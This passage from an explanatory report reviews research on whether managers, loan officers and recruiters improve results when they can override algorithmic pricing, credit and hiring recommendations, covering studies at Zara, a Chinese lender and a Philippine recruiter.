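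The technology is also old. According to that version, the experiment took place by 2018 and the pricing model was a form of linear regression. Salespeople followed the model's recommendations fairly rarely, though more often for clients and products they dealt with frequently.

### Why Zara's managers ignored good advice

At the fashion chain Zara, a manager in each country decides how far to cut prices each week during end-of-season clearance sales. In a 2008 trial, a system that recommended these prices raised revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced the system more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics* (2023), Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used data from seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

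Before the system arrived, managers looked mainly at how long the stock would last and tried to keep the number of separate prices small. Many kept to this rule of thumb even though their goal was now to maximise revenue. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week the stock would take to sell out was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that managers would depart from the recommendation, and with departures about 11% larger.

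A slow-selling product makes a manager nervous, and cutting the price gets it off the shelf. But an early cut loses revenue if enough customers will pay more later in the sale. Managers can see the unsold stock but not the revenue that a different price would have brought in.

Workload also mattered, but its effect depended on who ran the shops. When managers of Zara's own shops had more prices to set, they departed from the recommendations more often. Managers of franchises, which are independent businesses selling under Zara's name, showed a weak tendency to follow the recommendations more often. So a company can't assume that automation bias will lead busy employees to approve whatever the software recommends.

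Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the system was built to maximise, but this had no significant effect on whether they followed its advice. Next it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and revenue also rose.

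The study had no group in which the AI set prices alone, and it mainly measured whether managers followed the AI's advice. The 2008 trial and the later rise in revenue suggest that the advice was good on average, but some of the overrides may have been right. Zara's data can't show which ones, because nobody saw what the recommended price would have earned in the same country in the same week.

### When an override breaks a commitment

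Managers competing with a rival may also lose money by overriding an algorithm, even if each override looks sensible at the time. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a laboratory experiment with 300 participants. Each participant ran a firm that sold the same product as one competitor over many rounds. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. If the prices were equal, the firms shared the customers.

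Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 points each per round. If one charges 3, it takes all the customers and earns 180, but only until the rival reacts. The algorithm in the experiment had learned to start at 4 and stay there as long as the rival did. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4.

One group of participants set all their prices themselves. A second could hand pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game but then had to accept its prices until the game ended, which amounts to full automation. A third could take the algorithm's price as a recommendation and override it in any round. Across all games, participants adopted the algorithm 82% of the time when they could override it and 53% of the time when they could not.

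The table shows the average profit per firm per round, depending on whether the firms adopted the algorithm.

| Firms that adopted the algorithm | Binding | Overridable |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 each | 69 each |
| One | 57 for the adopter, 95 for its rival | 61 for the adopter, 61 for its rival |
| Neither | 50 each | 70 each |

When both firms adopted the algorithm, being able to override it reduced their profits by more than 40%. Participants often undercut the recommended price of 4. When the algorithm then recommended 1 so that both firms could start again, many chose a higher price, which delayed the return to 4. The option to override also made people more willing to use the algorithm, so a company that measured only how many of its managers had adopted it would have considered the overridable version a success despite the lower profits.

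Binding adoption paid off fully only if the rival also adopted, and many participants who kept control repeatedly undercut the algorithm, even though they would have earned more by cooperating with it. By the fifth and last game, the average market price was 3.1 where people set all the prices themselves, 2.7 with binding adoption and 2.2 with the overridable version. Total profit in this market rises and falls with the market price, so the firms without any algorithm earned the most.

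The experiment shows that an algorithm can be valuable to a firm because it commits the firm to a response that rivals can predict, and that letting a manager override it weakens this commitment. The experiment can't show whether managers' knowledge improves prices, because participants had no private information. The product never changed, demand was fixed and everyone knew the rules. Real competitors also rarely use the same algorithm or choose from only six prices.

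The profits in this experiment also came at the expense of customers, who would benefit from lower prices. Two firms that keep prices at 4 are colluding, even if they never speak to each other. An override that reduces a company's profit can therefore be good for the public, and competition authorities may be glad that managers often fail to follow this kind of advice.

### When a manager's knowledge outweighs the noise

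Private information alone does not make an override profitable. Huelden and colleagues cite research on hotel prices in which managers had, or believed they had, information that the algorithm lacked, but did not necessarily set better prices. Kesavan and colleagues use a short calculation from their car-parts experiment to explain how this can happen:

change in the forecast's error variance = V + 2C

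V is the variance of the changes that managers make to the forecast. C is the covariance between those changes and the algorithm's errors, where an error is the forecast minus actual demand. C is negative if managers tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes add V + 2C to the error variance, so managers reduce it only if C is below −V/2.

Suppose an algorithm's forecast is always wrong by 10 units and equally likely to be too high or too low. A manager changes every forecast by 10 units and picks the right direction 60% of the time. The final forecast is exactly right in 60% of cases and wrong by 20 units in the other 40%. The mean squared error rises from 100 to 160, even though the manager picks the right direction more often than chance would. With changes of this size, the manager would have to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce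 the error.

If the same manager changed each forecast by only 2 units, the mean squared error would fall to 96. Their knowledge is equally good in both cases, but in the first they act as if it were much better than it is, and this overconfidence can cause a loss even when the information is useful.

The car-parts merchants passed the test comfortably. Their changes had a variance of about 2,361, so C had to be below about −1,181. It was about −2,065, which means the changes lowered the error variance by about 1,768. The changes hardly altered the average forecast, so the merchants were adjusting the right products in the right direction, not just correcting a tendency of the software to forecast too high or too low.

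Companies may still have reason to allow large changes. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite earlier work on sales forecasts in which large adjustments improved accuracy and small ones did not. A manager who doubles a forecast probably has specific information, such as news of a big order, while one who moves it by 2% may just want some input. A company could ask for a reason with each large change and later check which reasons were good.

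Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler form of human control, in which a manager sets a ceiling on the algorithm's price and the final price is the lower of the two. In their example, the software at a petrol station recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and sets a ceiling of $5.00, so the final price is $5.00.

With enough data and a suitable model, the algorithm's price approaches the best price, and the ceiling usually adds nothing. Chen and colleagues identify three situations where the ceiling can still help: the algorithm leaves out competitors' prices, it assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or its data contain errors. This is a mathematical result about simple rules and linear regression, and they did not test it on real managers. But a company can check for these problems before it pays for human review.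 The petrol station, for example, might only need to buy a feed of its competitors' prices.

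## Do loan officers who can overrule a credit model improve lending?

The evidence is mixed on whether loan officers who can overrule a credit model improve lending, though they seem well placed to do so because they can talk to the applicant. In one field experiment, people who reviewed a model's recommendations made better lending decisions than the model alone. In another, a model earned about 10% more than human underwriters, but the experiment didn't include people reviewing the model's decisions. The most detailed study of officers with the final say was at a Chinese lender, and its result changed between versions. In a December 2025 version, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's would have. In the April 2026 revision, they earned slightly more.

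### Loans that nobody made

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, whereas Zalando could see how a product sold after it blocked a manager's discount. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. The problem affects any comparison of human final say with full automation if the comparison relies on a lender's ordinary records.

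| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | Outcome known | Outcome unknown, though the AI alone would have made the loan |
| AI recommends refusal | Outcome known | Outcome unknown, but nobody would have made the loan |

A lender's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This doesn't affect the comparison between the officer and the AI when both refuse, but it does when the officer turns away applicants whom the AI would have accepted. Refusing 100 such applicants probably cost the lender a good deal of interest if 98 of them would have repaid, but saved it a lot of money if 40 would have defaulted.

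The randomised comparison suggested for the shoe shop also avoids this problem, provided the lender compares profit per application. A refusal counts as zero profit, so the lender doesn't need to know whether the refused applicant would have repaid. The lender can also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept any losses as the cost of finding out whether they repay.

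### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then gave officers the final say, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how much the model could offset risk by charging more. Competition was also growing, and the company wanted a broader range of customers, for whom soft information probably mattered more.

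The company therefore has years of experience with full automation, but comparing profits before and after the change would be a poor measure of the officers' effect. The cap, the competition and the mix of customers all changed at around the same time.

Under the new system, a customer officer helps each applicant to apply. The AI then draws on more than 20,000 variables, including central-bank credit records and data bought from other firms. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer then decides and has to write down the reasons.

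The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Officers set more generous terms than the AI recommended. On average, they approved 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, charged 14.5% annual interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed 25 months to repay instead of 17.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. This figure doesn't measure how often officers overrode the AI's refusals, because the data leave out applicants whom both the AI and the officer turned down. Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. The company told the researchers, without giving a count, that officers rarely refuse a loan the AI has approved, which would make the selective labels problem small here.

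Miao Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, suggests reporting how often officers refused loans the AI had approved, broken down by month, officer, industry and the AI's risk assessment. If officers refused fewer than 5% of these loans, Liu would not worry much. At 20% or 30%, the findings about which officers add value would need stronger caveats.

### What would the AI have earned?

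Nobody observed what these borrowers would have done under the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to calculate it. For each loan they worked out

officer's advantage = 100 × (profit under the officer's terms − calculated profit under the AI's terms) / amount lent

Profit is the present value of everything the borrower paid, including any money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. The researchers discounted the payments at the rate at which Chinese banks lend to each other. The calculation leaves out the officers' wages, although every application takes an officer half an hour.

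To simulate the AI's terms, they scaled the loan in proportion to the credit limit the AI had recommended and applied the AI's interest rate. They assumed that the borrower's repayment or default would have been the same as what actually happened.

In the paper's example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The client borrowed 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Since the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed the client would have borrowed half as much under the AI's terms, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's advantage is therefore 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

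But the AI's higher rate earned almost 7% of the amount lent, against just under 6% for the officer's. The officer comes out ahead only if the AI's lower limit would have halved the borrowing, as assumed. The client borrowed 100,000 yuan, which the AI's limit also allowed. Had the client borrowed that amount at the AI's rate, the AI would have earned about 6,980 yuan, roughly 1,050 more than the officer.

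Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that clients with higher limits borrow more, almost in proportion. But businesses that need more money may also get higher limits, so this pattern doesn't show that halving a given client's limit would halve what they borrow.

### Why the average changed sign

On these assumptions, the officers' average advantage over the AI was 0.209% of the amount lent, and the median was 0.177%. Chen and colleagues report that officers did better than the AI on 57% of the loans. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and 12,109 under the AI's. Results varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of about 6% and a long tail of bad decisions. After the researchers limited the most extreme values, the worst decision still cost 23.6% of the amount lent, and the best gained 11.4%.

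The December 2025 version of the study put the average at about −0.5%, with the median near zero and officers ahead on 52% of the loans. The loans were the same in both versions. The results differ because the researchers changed how they valued the AI's refusals. In the earlier version, they valued a refused loan at the interest rate the AI had attached to it. In the later one, they assumed the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the average rate on the previous month's loans.

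Suppose an AI refuses an applicant but assigns the loan a rate of 18%, when the average rate last month was 14%. The officer overrules it and lends 100,000 yuan for a year at 15%, and the borrower repays in full. The money costs the lender 2%, so the lender earns 13,000 yuan from the officer's decision.

| What happens to the money if the AI decides alone | AI-only profit | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
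| The lender makes the refused loan anyway, at 18% | 16,000 | −3,000 |
| It lends to someone else, at 14% | 12,000 | +1,000 |
| It finds nobody else to lend to | 0 | +13,000 |

The first row does not represent full automation well, because an AI that decides alone would not make a loan it had refused. The revised method is an improvement, but it assumes that other suitable borrowers were waiting. That may not have held here, since the company had brought its officers back partly because it wanted more customers. If the money would otherwise have gone unlent, the officers' approvals were worth much more than the study's average suggests.

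Lending more is a real benefit, but it is different from judging each loan better. On the study's averages, officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended and earned 8.6% more profit, so they earned less profit per yuan of credit. The difference between the officer's amount and the AI's also explains more of the variation in the officers' advantage than the interest rate, the term or whether the officer reversed a refusal.

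The company might have been able to grow without the officers. If most of the borrowers the AI would have refused turned out to be profitable, its cut-off may have been too strict, and a looser one might have brought in much of the same business without interviews. Or perhaps the officers picked out the good applicants from a group that really was risky. To find out which, the company would have to approve some of the refused applicants at random and see how they repay.

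### Defaults that the calculation holds fixed

Liu mainly objects to the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted equally often under the AI's terms. If a shopkeeper defaults because the officer lent too much for too long, the calculation counts the AI's smaller, shorter loan as a default too, which hides the most damaging overrides. The assumption can also make overrides look worse than they were, since the AI's higher interest rate might have pushed into default some borrowers who managed to pay the officer's rate.

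The assumption creates another problem for the loans that the AI refused, because the calculation has the imaginary replacement borrower repay exactly as well or as badly as the real one did. Officers therefore get no credit for spotting a reliable client and little blame for approving a bad risk. The study can measure whether officers set more profitable terms than the AI, but it can hardly measure whether they choose better borrowers.

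Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on the loans that had not defaulted and found similar patterns. This provides some evidence about the terms of safe loans, but it leaves out the defaulted loans, which are the ones that worry Liu. Liu suggests, among other things, estimating how the chance of late payment depends on a loan's amount, rate and term, and then predicting that chance for the AI's terms.

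Very few borrowers in the data failed to repay the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame them into paying. With so few losses, Chen and colleagues could not study whether officers prevent them. Lending more will also nearly always look profitable in a year when almost everyone repays the principal. A lender that loses its money when a client can't repay could get quite different results from the same officers.

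### Which officers added value, and when

The study is more informative about differences between loans than about the average. The officers' written comments explaining their decisions gave the researchers a rare view of soft information. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of these comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. The table shows how the officers' advantage differed when a factor was present, in percentage points of the amount lent. The last two columns split the year at 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it judged its officers.

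| Factor | Share of loans | Whole year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Family would support the borrower | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
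| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
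| Decision around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All five signs of soft information were associated with better results for the officers. The effects were modest, with an explanation of a lawsuit or an odd cash flow worth about 660 yuan on a loan of 150,000 yuan. The effects also depend partly on assuming that clients borrow in proportion to their limits. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that clients would have borrowed the same amount, up to the AI's limit, the effects of long comments, business prospects and family support became too small to distinguish from chance.

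The results for the explanations were the most consistent across versions of the analysis. In one case, an officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a now-finished house renovation. The AI had data on the debts but probably not on the reason for them. Such private information is particularly useful because it changes the meaning of a fact the model already has. A promise of family support is harder to check, and an officer who has decided to lend more may also put more effort into finding reasons to write down.

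Liu points out that selection could exaggerate the value of soft information. The comments are mostly favourable and come only from approved loans, so the data leave out applicants who told the officer a good story and were still rejected.

Personal ties and sales targets made officers' decisions worse. Officers from the borrower's home province did about one percentage point worse, possibly because they were lenient. Officers also did worse when the customer officer worked in a remote area, where loan officers visit less often to check that customer officers describe applicants honestly, and when they had approved fewer loans that day than their colleagues usually had by that hour. The company encouraged them to compete by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

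The largest effect in the table is for borrowers who had loans from other institutions. These cases are complicated because the officer has to work out how the debts affect each other and which lender gets paid first. Chen and colleagues treat the poor results as a sign of algorithm aversion, since the officers' screen marks such loans and officers should know that the AI handles them well. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But officers who tried hard to use the AI's advice could also do badly on these loans because the loans are difficult, and the data don't clearly show which explanation is right.

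Officers also did slightly worse during the busiest hours and around public holidays, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue. This result is weaker than the one for complicated loans, and it disappeared when the researchers changed their assumption about how much clients would borrow.

None of these factors predicts well whether an officer will beat the AI on a particular loan. Models that each combined one factor with controls for the month, industry and officer explained at most 2.4% of the variation in the officers' advantage.

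### What changed when defaults counted

In the first half of 2024, the company had no formal rule for judging loan officers, though the number of loans they approved was an important target. From 1 July, it judged them equally on that number and on the default rate of the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months.

Officers then seem to have made better use of some soft information. The value of a comment on family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points. The harm when officer and borrower shared a home province fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, which could be due to chance. Officers who favoured borrowers from their own province now risked losing part of their bonus.

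Other problems got worse. Officers did even worse on borrowers with several loans, and deciding at peak hours, which had done no harm before, now worsened their results by 0.60 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on loan quality, and that the added care tired them out. Falling behind colleagues also did more harm than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of their evaluation.

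The company applied the new rule to all its officers, so other changes may explain part of the difference. Around the same time, it separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, and this alone might have reduced the pressure to approve applications.

Experiments also suggest that incentives affect loan officers' judgment. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) ran a series of experiments with loan officers from commercial banks. Strong performance pay led officers to screen applications more carefully and lend more profitably, but the effect was weaker when the pay was delayed. Schemes that rewarded officers for lending freely also led them to rate the same kinds of loans as less risky. So an officer whose bonus depends on volume may override a model's refusal because they sincerely believe the loan is safe enough to make.

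### Overruling a model whose reasons don't fit

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu and co-authors, comes closer to directly testing the effect of letting people make the final decision. It compared decisions made by human evaluators, by an algorithm, and by evaluators working with the algorithm. It also varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

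Evaluators working with the algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. In the investment-advice experiment by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, giving a banker the final say left the quality of the advice about the same.

The algorithm was already very accurate, and too much disagreement with it made decisions worse. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected a specific mistake.

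Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they overrode it, but a larger share of their overrides were correct. Most of the improvement came from good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused. Evaluators approved more of them without approving many more applicants who went on to default.

The reasons helped because they sometimes contradicted each other. For example, a model might recommend refusal while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors, which gives an evaluator grounds to look more closely at the application. By contrast, when evaluators in the experiment simply judged applicants differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often but did not make better decisions.

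This lesson is more practical than telling staff to be sceptical, because the lender can use software to find such contradictions. It could then send only the applications that contain them to a person, provided that is where most of the useful overrides occur.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, which also varied the amount of information and the explanations evaluators received. Evaluators improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both a large amount of information and the explanations. A person with little information can't tell whether an explanation fits the applicant, and someone with a thick file but no explanation doesn't know where to look. The two papers have such similar designs that they should count for less than two independent confirmations.

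### Trade credit and car loans

A supplier gives trade credit when it ships goods and lets the customer pay later. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a company that sells credit scores to such suppliers. They added a slider to its software so that a supplier's staff could raise or lower the machine's score for a customer. According to an earlier version of the paper, a random half of the 428 lenders in the experiment got the slider.

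Credit risk fell more among lenders with the slider. The effect was strongest for privately owned clients without social media accounts, probably because a scoring company can find little information about them. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that departures from the recommended credit line preceded larger falls in late payment and bigger orders. A supplier can always cut its credit risk by lending less, but these suppliers lowered their risk without losing sales.

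This is good evidence that discretion can help, because the slider was assigned at random. But the experiment tested the effect of giving lenders a better way to use the final say they already had. It didn't compare them with full automation, since lenders without the slider also treated the machine's score as one input and made their own decisions.

The evidence against human lenders comes mainly from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. The experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. Machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than human-underwritten loans.

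Underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also larger near cut-offs where underwriters had a reason to bend the rules. Chen and colleagues describe the conflict of interest in that study as a temptation to underprice loans to win customers.

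Earlier work by Liu on a small-business lender in China helps explain why people do worse than models. A machine-learning model beat the lender's loan officers, who used fewer of the recorded facts, combined them in simpler ways, and gave too much weight to whatever stood out. The officers were worse at reading a file, but that is only part of the job, and they may still have had something to add.

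### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | AI-only results | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' terms with the AI's, on approved loans | Calculated | Officers slightly ahead or behind, depending on how refusals are valued |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | People, algorithm, and people with the algorithm | Observed | People with the algorithm did best |
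| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with and without a way to adjust the score | None | More discretion, lower credit risk |
| Jansen and colleagues | Human underwriters with machine underwriters | Observed | The machine earned 10.2% more |

Jansen and colleagues show that a lender choosing between people and a machine to make car loan decisions should probably choose the machine, but they don't show what would have happened if people had reviewed the machine's decisions. A model can outperform people working alone and still benefit from their corrections, as in Lu's experiment. The laboratory results give some reason to doubt that review would have helped, since giving humans the final say usually lowered performance where the AI was better alone, but that was an average over very different tasks.

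The kind of information people had may explain much of the remaining difference. Staff at a supplier may know a client from years of orders, and the Chinese officers interviewed every applicant. In trade credit, discretion helped most where public information was scarce, just as the car-parts merchants improved forecasts most for products with a short sales history. People did worst when they had to combine a lot of recorded information, such as on complex car loans in America and borrowers with several debts in China.

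Lenders often send their most difficult applications to a loan officer. An application may be difficult because the model has too little information about the applicant, in which case the officer could learn more through a conversation. It may also be difficult because the model has a lot of information that is hard to combine, and then the officer is likely to do worse than the model. Sending officers every applicant with a thin credit file could therefore raise profits, while sending them every applicant with five existing loans could lower profits.

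## Does leaving the hiring decision to recruiters produce better hires?

The main evidence on human control of hiring decisions is an older study of managers who could overrule a job test. Those who overruled it more often ended up with workers who left sooner. Recent experiments tested AI that interviews applicants, but people made the hiring decisions in every group, so the results don't show whether companies get better staff when recruiters keep the final say.

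*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that an AI can safely make final hiring decisions. Few researchers have tested letting an AI decide, so this finding doesn't show that people decide better.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. PSG received about 70,000 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

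The voice agent said at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

Jabarian and Henkel's August 2025 version gives the detailed results for the two groups that had no choice of interviewer.

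| Per 1,000 applications | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more workers who stayed at least a month. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews and 13% had predicted higher.

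The AI interviews produced more hires, and about 82% of the people who started work were still there after a month in both groups. Per 1,000 applications, the AI interviews added about eight workers who stayed at least a month and two who left sooner. This is a good result, because recruiters who lowered their standards to hire more people would probably have hired worse ones. The 2026 version also reports that hired workers were no less productive.

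The AI seems to have done better mainly because it was more thorough. Its median interview covered nine of the guide's 14 topics, compared with five for the recruiters. The 2026 version also stresses consistency. When recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the interviewer. The metals retailer's pricing model probably helped similarly, by reducing salespeople's inconsistency.

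About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. The results in the table include these failures because they cover everyone assigned to the AI.

Among applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience may be one reason, because the AI could interview them at any hour, including right after the invitation. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. According to a follow-up analysis described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a firm that treats the choice as a sign of ability hires more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned the interviewer at random.

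### The wait for a recruiter's decision

The AI reached applicants sooner than recruiters did, but the applicants it interviewed then waited longer for a decision. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days when the AI interviewed them and 2.6 days when a recruiter did. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 days without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

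These figures measure waiting time, not minutes of work. A recruiter reviewing an AI interview has to start from the transcript or recording, while one who has just interviewed the applicant already knows what they said. Full automation could remove this wait, which would be useful in a market where applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once.

Cost was a weaker argument for the AI. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter cost about $2.48 at Philippine wages, while one by an AI cost between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. Their estimate doesn't separately count any extra time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct.

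Recruiters also gave less weight to interviews conducted by AI. An interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a 10 percentage point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had conducted the interview, but only about 7 points when the AI had. Recruiters also relied more on the language test after AI interviews. They may have been right to be cautious about conversations they had not taken part in, or algorithm aversion may have led them to undervalue interviews that were more informative than their own.

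### The comparison that is missing

The experiment compares two ways of collecting information for the same human decision. It is good evidence for automating this kind of interview, but it doesn't test whether recruiters should keep the hiring decision. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* explains that recruiters made the final choice, although its title could suggest that the AI chose better people. The result doesn't support the co-pilot model either, because good outcomes with recruiters in charge don't show that recruiters caused them.

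An AI-only arm would have been fairly easy to add. The firm could have picked a random share of the applicants the AI interviewed and let a model decide which of them got offers, based on their transcripts and test scores. As in lending, the firm would have needed to compare results across all applicants, including those it rejected.

The comparison would also have to include the cost of training people who soon leave. Otherwise a model could look better than recruiters just by making more offers.

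Automating the interview may weaken one argument for leaving the final decision to recruiters, which is that they have information a model lacks. Recruiters who interview applicants learn things such as how someone explained a gap between jobs. If an AI conducts the interview instead, that explanation is in a transcript that a model can also process. Recruiters may still interpret it better.

### AI interviews against résumés

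*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar AI interviewer for junior technical jobs in two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1. The AI talked with each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, set a short coding task and gave recruiters a report rating each skill.

In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four jobs completed the AI interview. Recruiters saw the AI interview report for a random half of them and only the résumé and a computer-generated résumé score for the rest. They shortlisted 140 people for a final interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know whether recruiters had seen a candidate's report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about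 3% of the time.

The other experiment added the AI interview to an ordinary hiring process for one job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from the group invited to an AI interview and 35 from the group without one. Nineteen of those from the AI interview group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the other group. The difference of seven people could easily be due to chance, even though it is large as a percentage. Recruiters using the AI also had almost three times as many applicants to choose from.

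People again made the decisions in every group. Recruiters drew up the shortlists and managers chose who passed, so neither experiment shows what recruiters added to the AI's ratings. The platform could have tested this by sending the 35 candidates with the highest AI scores straight to the same manager.

One result suggests that the AI's ratings accounted for much of the improvement. In the four-job experiment, the manager passed about 54% of the candidates whom the AI had rated highly on technical skills, whether or not their recruiter had seen the report. The report helped recruiters find more of these candidates, and software could also have picked them out. But the manager saw only candidates whom recruiters had chosen, so it is unclear how well the others the AI rated highly would have done.

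The AI's ratings seem to have been useful because résumés were unreliable. In the larger experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A software developer who checked 60 transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings agreed with 96% of them.

Past data from the platform also suggest that the interviews were most useful for hiring junior staff. Aka and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a random candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI's ratings raised this from 62% to 79% for junior jobs, and from 78% to 86% for others. The AI report therefore added most when an applicant had little track record, which is also when loan officers and merchants tended to help most.

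About three-quarters of the applicants invited did not complete the interview, and each hour that recruiters saved took roughly 53 hours of candidates' time. The researchers didn't observe how well the people who passed went on to do their jobs.

Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill that comes closer to testing the AI's own choices. In it, a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did. Like the car-loan experiment, the study didn't test how people do when they review the machine's choices.

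### Managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied what happens when managers overrule a recommendation. They used data from 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and had begun testing job applicants. According to an earlier version of the paper by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it.

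The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the grades but could hire whomever they liked. Workers tend to leave such jobs quickly, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test increased hires' time in the job by about 15%.

The data didn't record managers' reasons, so the researchers inferred overrides from who got hired. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-graded applicant in the same pool went without a job:

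exceptions = Y × g + R × (g + y)

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. The exception rate is the result divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool.

Suppose two green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has made one exception, because one yellow applicant got a job ahead of one green applicant. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made four exceptions, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 25%.

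Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicant pools, those who overruled the test at higher rates hired people who left sooner on average. The reverse should hold if managers mostly overruled the test because they had useful private information. Green applicants whom managers passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

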